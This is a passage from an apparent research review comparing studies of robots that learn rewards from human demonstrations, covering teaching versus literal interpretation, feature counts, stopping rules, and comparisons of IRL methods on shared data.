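In one group in Milli and Dragan's data, many more people than that seem to have taught. Their teaching model fitted 70% of the group, or 21 of 30 people, better than the literal model did. Because the group is small, the 95% interval for this share is wide, from about 52% to 83%. If the numbers from the cooking simulation carried over, the pragmatic robot would do clearly better even at the lower end.

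They didn't. With the real demonstrations, the literal robot did slightly better, though not significantly.

Unlike the coloured-tile experiment, the cooking pilot favoured the pragmatic robot, but its conditions also suited that robot better. Participants in the pilot knew which robot would treat their actions as teaching and could see how it responded. In the coloured-tile experiment, participants were showing another person what to do, with no robot present. Across all recipe numbers in the pilot, the pragmatic robot's advantage in successful meals fell just short of significance (p = 0.08), so the two studies conflict less than their main results suggest.

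The result about when to stop collecting demonstrations also reversed with real people. In Trinh and colleagues' simulations of the grid and driving tasks, stopping when the policy became stable took a median of 12% fewer demonstrations than using the regret bound. With real people, it took about twice as many in the grid task and almost three times as many in the driving task. One possible reason is that people who choose informative states keep changing the robot's policy, which delays stability and helps the regret bound.

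### More features to teach

With more features, the person has more to explain in a single trajectory of the same length. In the 2016 experiment by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the instructive demonstrator's advantage in KL divergence and distance between rewards was smaller with 10 features than with 3. They report no such difference for regret. They interpret this to mean that teaching is easier with three features.

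This seems plausible. A person can visit two or three landmarks in one trajectory and show how much they like each, but with ten landmarks most of the comparisons will be missing. The units probably don't explain the result, because rewards built from ten features tend to vary more, which should make the distances larger.

When the number of demonstrations is not limited, extra features make the teaching set larger. Brown and Niekum varied the number of features on a 6 × 6 grid, with demonstrations of up to six steps. Their set-cover method chose more demonstrations as the number of features grew. With the older volume method, the number of demonstrations levelled off and even fell slightly. From ten features upwards, the volume method consistently chose too few, even when the teacher's policy had no ties that could cause errors.

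To leave no line of weights open in both directions, the demonstrations must supply at least as many half-spaces as there are features. One state-action pair in a world with four actions supplies at most three half-spaces, so eight features need at least three pairs. The set-cover method used 17 pairs on average, so this minimum is a poor guide to how many a person should expect to give. The comparison with random pairs used only eight features, so it doesn't show whether choosing pairs carefully helps more as features are added.

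In the cooking pilot, the pragmatic robot was clearly better only with five recipes, which suggests that the benefit grows with the number of possibilities. But the pilot changed the robot's interpretation, whereas the 2016 experiment changed the person's demonstration. The number of recipes is also not equivalent to the number of features, because a few features can produce many candidate rewards. Three tile colours, each safe or penalised, give eight candidate rewards, and ten colours would give 1,024.

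Teaching may help most on problems of intermediate size. With only two or three candidate rewards, ordinary behaviour is often enough to identify the right one, and with many features, one demonstration can't convey them all. A test with two feature counts and a pilot with 12 people are not enough to establish this pattern.

### What recurs

The best-supported finding is that a literal robot learns more from demonstrations chosen to inform it. This holds for single trajectories in the 2016 simulation, for state-action pairs in the teaching-set experiment, and for people in the coloured-tile experiment. In Trinh and colleagues' study, people gave over 60% fewer demonstrations than simulated demonstrators that chose states at random. This fits the finding but is weaker evidence, because the two groups may differ in more than their choice of states.

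Trinh and colleagues also ran a small test that varied how informative the demonstrations were. Some were redundant or would have suited many tasks, and others showed clearly what mattered. The more ambiguous the demonstrations were, the more additional ones the robot requested. This supports the same explanation without relying on people's intentions.

A robot also does worse when it treats a literal person as a teacher. Milli and Dragan found this with real demonstrations, and the cooking simulation shows it for noisy literal people. The size of the drop varies, so neither result gives a general estimate of how many people must teach for a pragmatic robot to be worth using.

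Two groups found weaknesses in AVRIL, the fast variational method. Mandyam and colleagues found higher or similar regret in the sepsis task, and Bajgar and colleagues found that its posterior was much too narrow. Each group was proposing a competing method, but their agreement is still informative because they examined different tasks and kinds of error.

Other results are supported by less evidence. The evidence for BIO-IRL, Brown and Niekum's method that assumes the demonstrations come from a teacher, comes mainly from the sorting task, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method on a single game. The clear advantage at five recipes comes from one pilot, and the gain from reusing demonstrations of earlier tasks comes mainly from one medical simulator.

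### Repeated tests and shared data

Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile demonstrations, which Milli and Dragan reused, come closest to a shared benchmark. Ho also shared code with them. Milli and Dragan's study is a reanalysis of the same people's behaviour rather than a replication, so any peculiarity of that group or task would affect both sets of results.

Malik and colleagues repeated part of their work with a simulated Mars rover on a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks. The person knows the value of each type of rock and takes turns steering with the rover. The standard planners ran out of memory once the rover could take more than one step per turn, but the modified planner found an optimal policy for two-step turns within two hours. This confirms the computational advantage in another task but doesn't test whether people teach.

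Trinh and colleagues link to the code for their methods and experiments, so other researchers can test the stopping rule on new demonstrators.

There are also direct comparisons on the same data:

- In the ball-sorting test, ordinary Bayesian IRL and BIO-IRL received the same trajectories in the same order.
- Milli and Dragan gave their literal and pragmatic robots the same human trajectories.
- Bajgar and colleagues ran QVIRL, AVRIL and the slower sampler ValueWalk on the same gridworlds.

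Within each of these comparisons, the difference comes from the method, not from chance differences in the demonstrations. The KD-BIRL comparison is less even because its robot received complete demonstrations from the earlier tasks, while one version of AVRIL received only the mean and variance of the rewards in them. The mean and variance leave out which behaviour each reward produced, and KD-BIRL uses that information.

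The KD-BIRL and QVIRL tests both include AVRIL, but it can't be used to compare results across them. One test measured regret in a medical simulator with three learned features, and the other compared posteriors on small grids, so the same method could beat AVRIL by very different margins in the two tests.

The coloured-tile experiment would allow a fairer test of several of these methods. The true rewards are known, each demonstration is a single human trajectory, and eight candidate reward functions are few enough to compute the posterior exactly. Researchers could report accuracy, regret and calibration for every method on the same trajectories.
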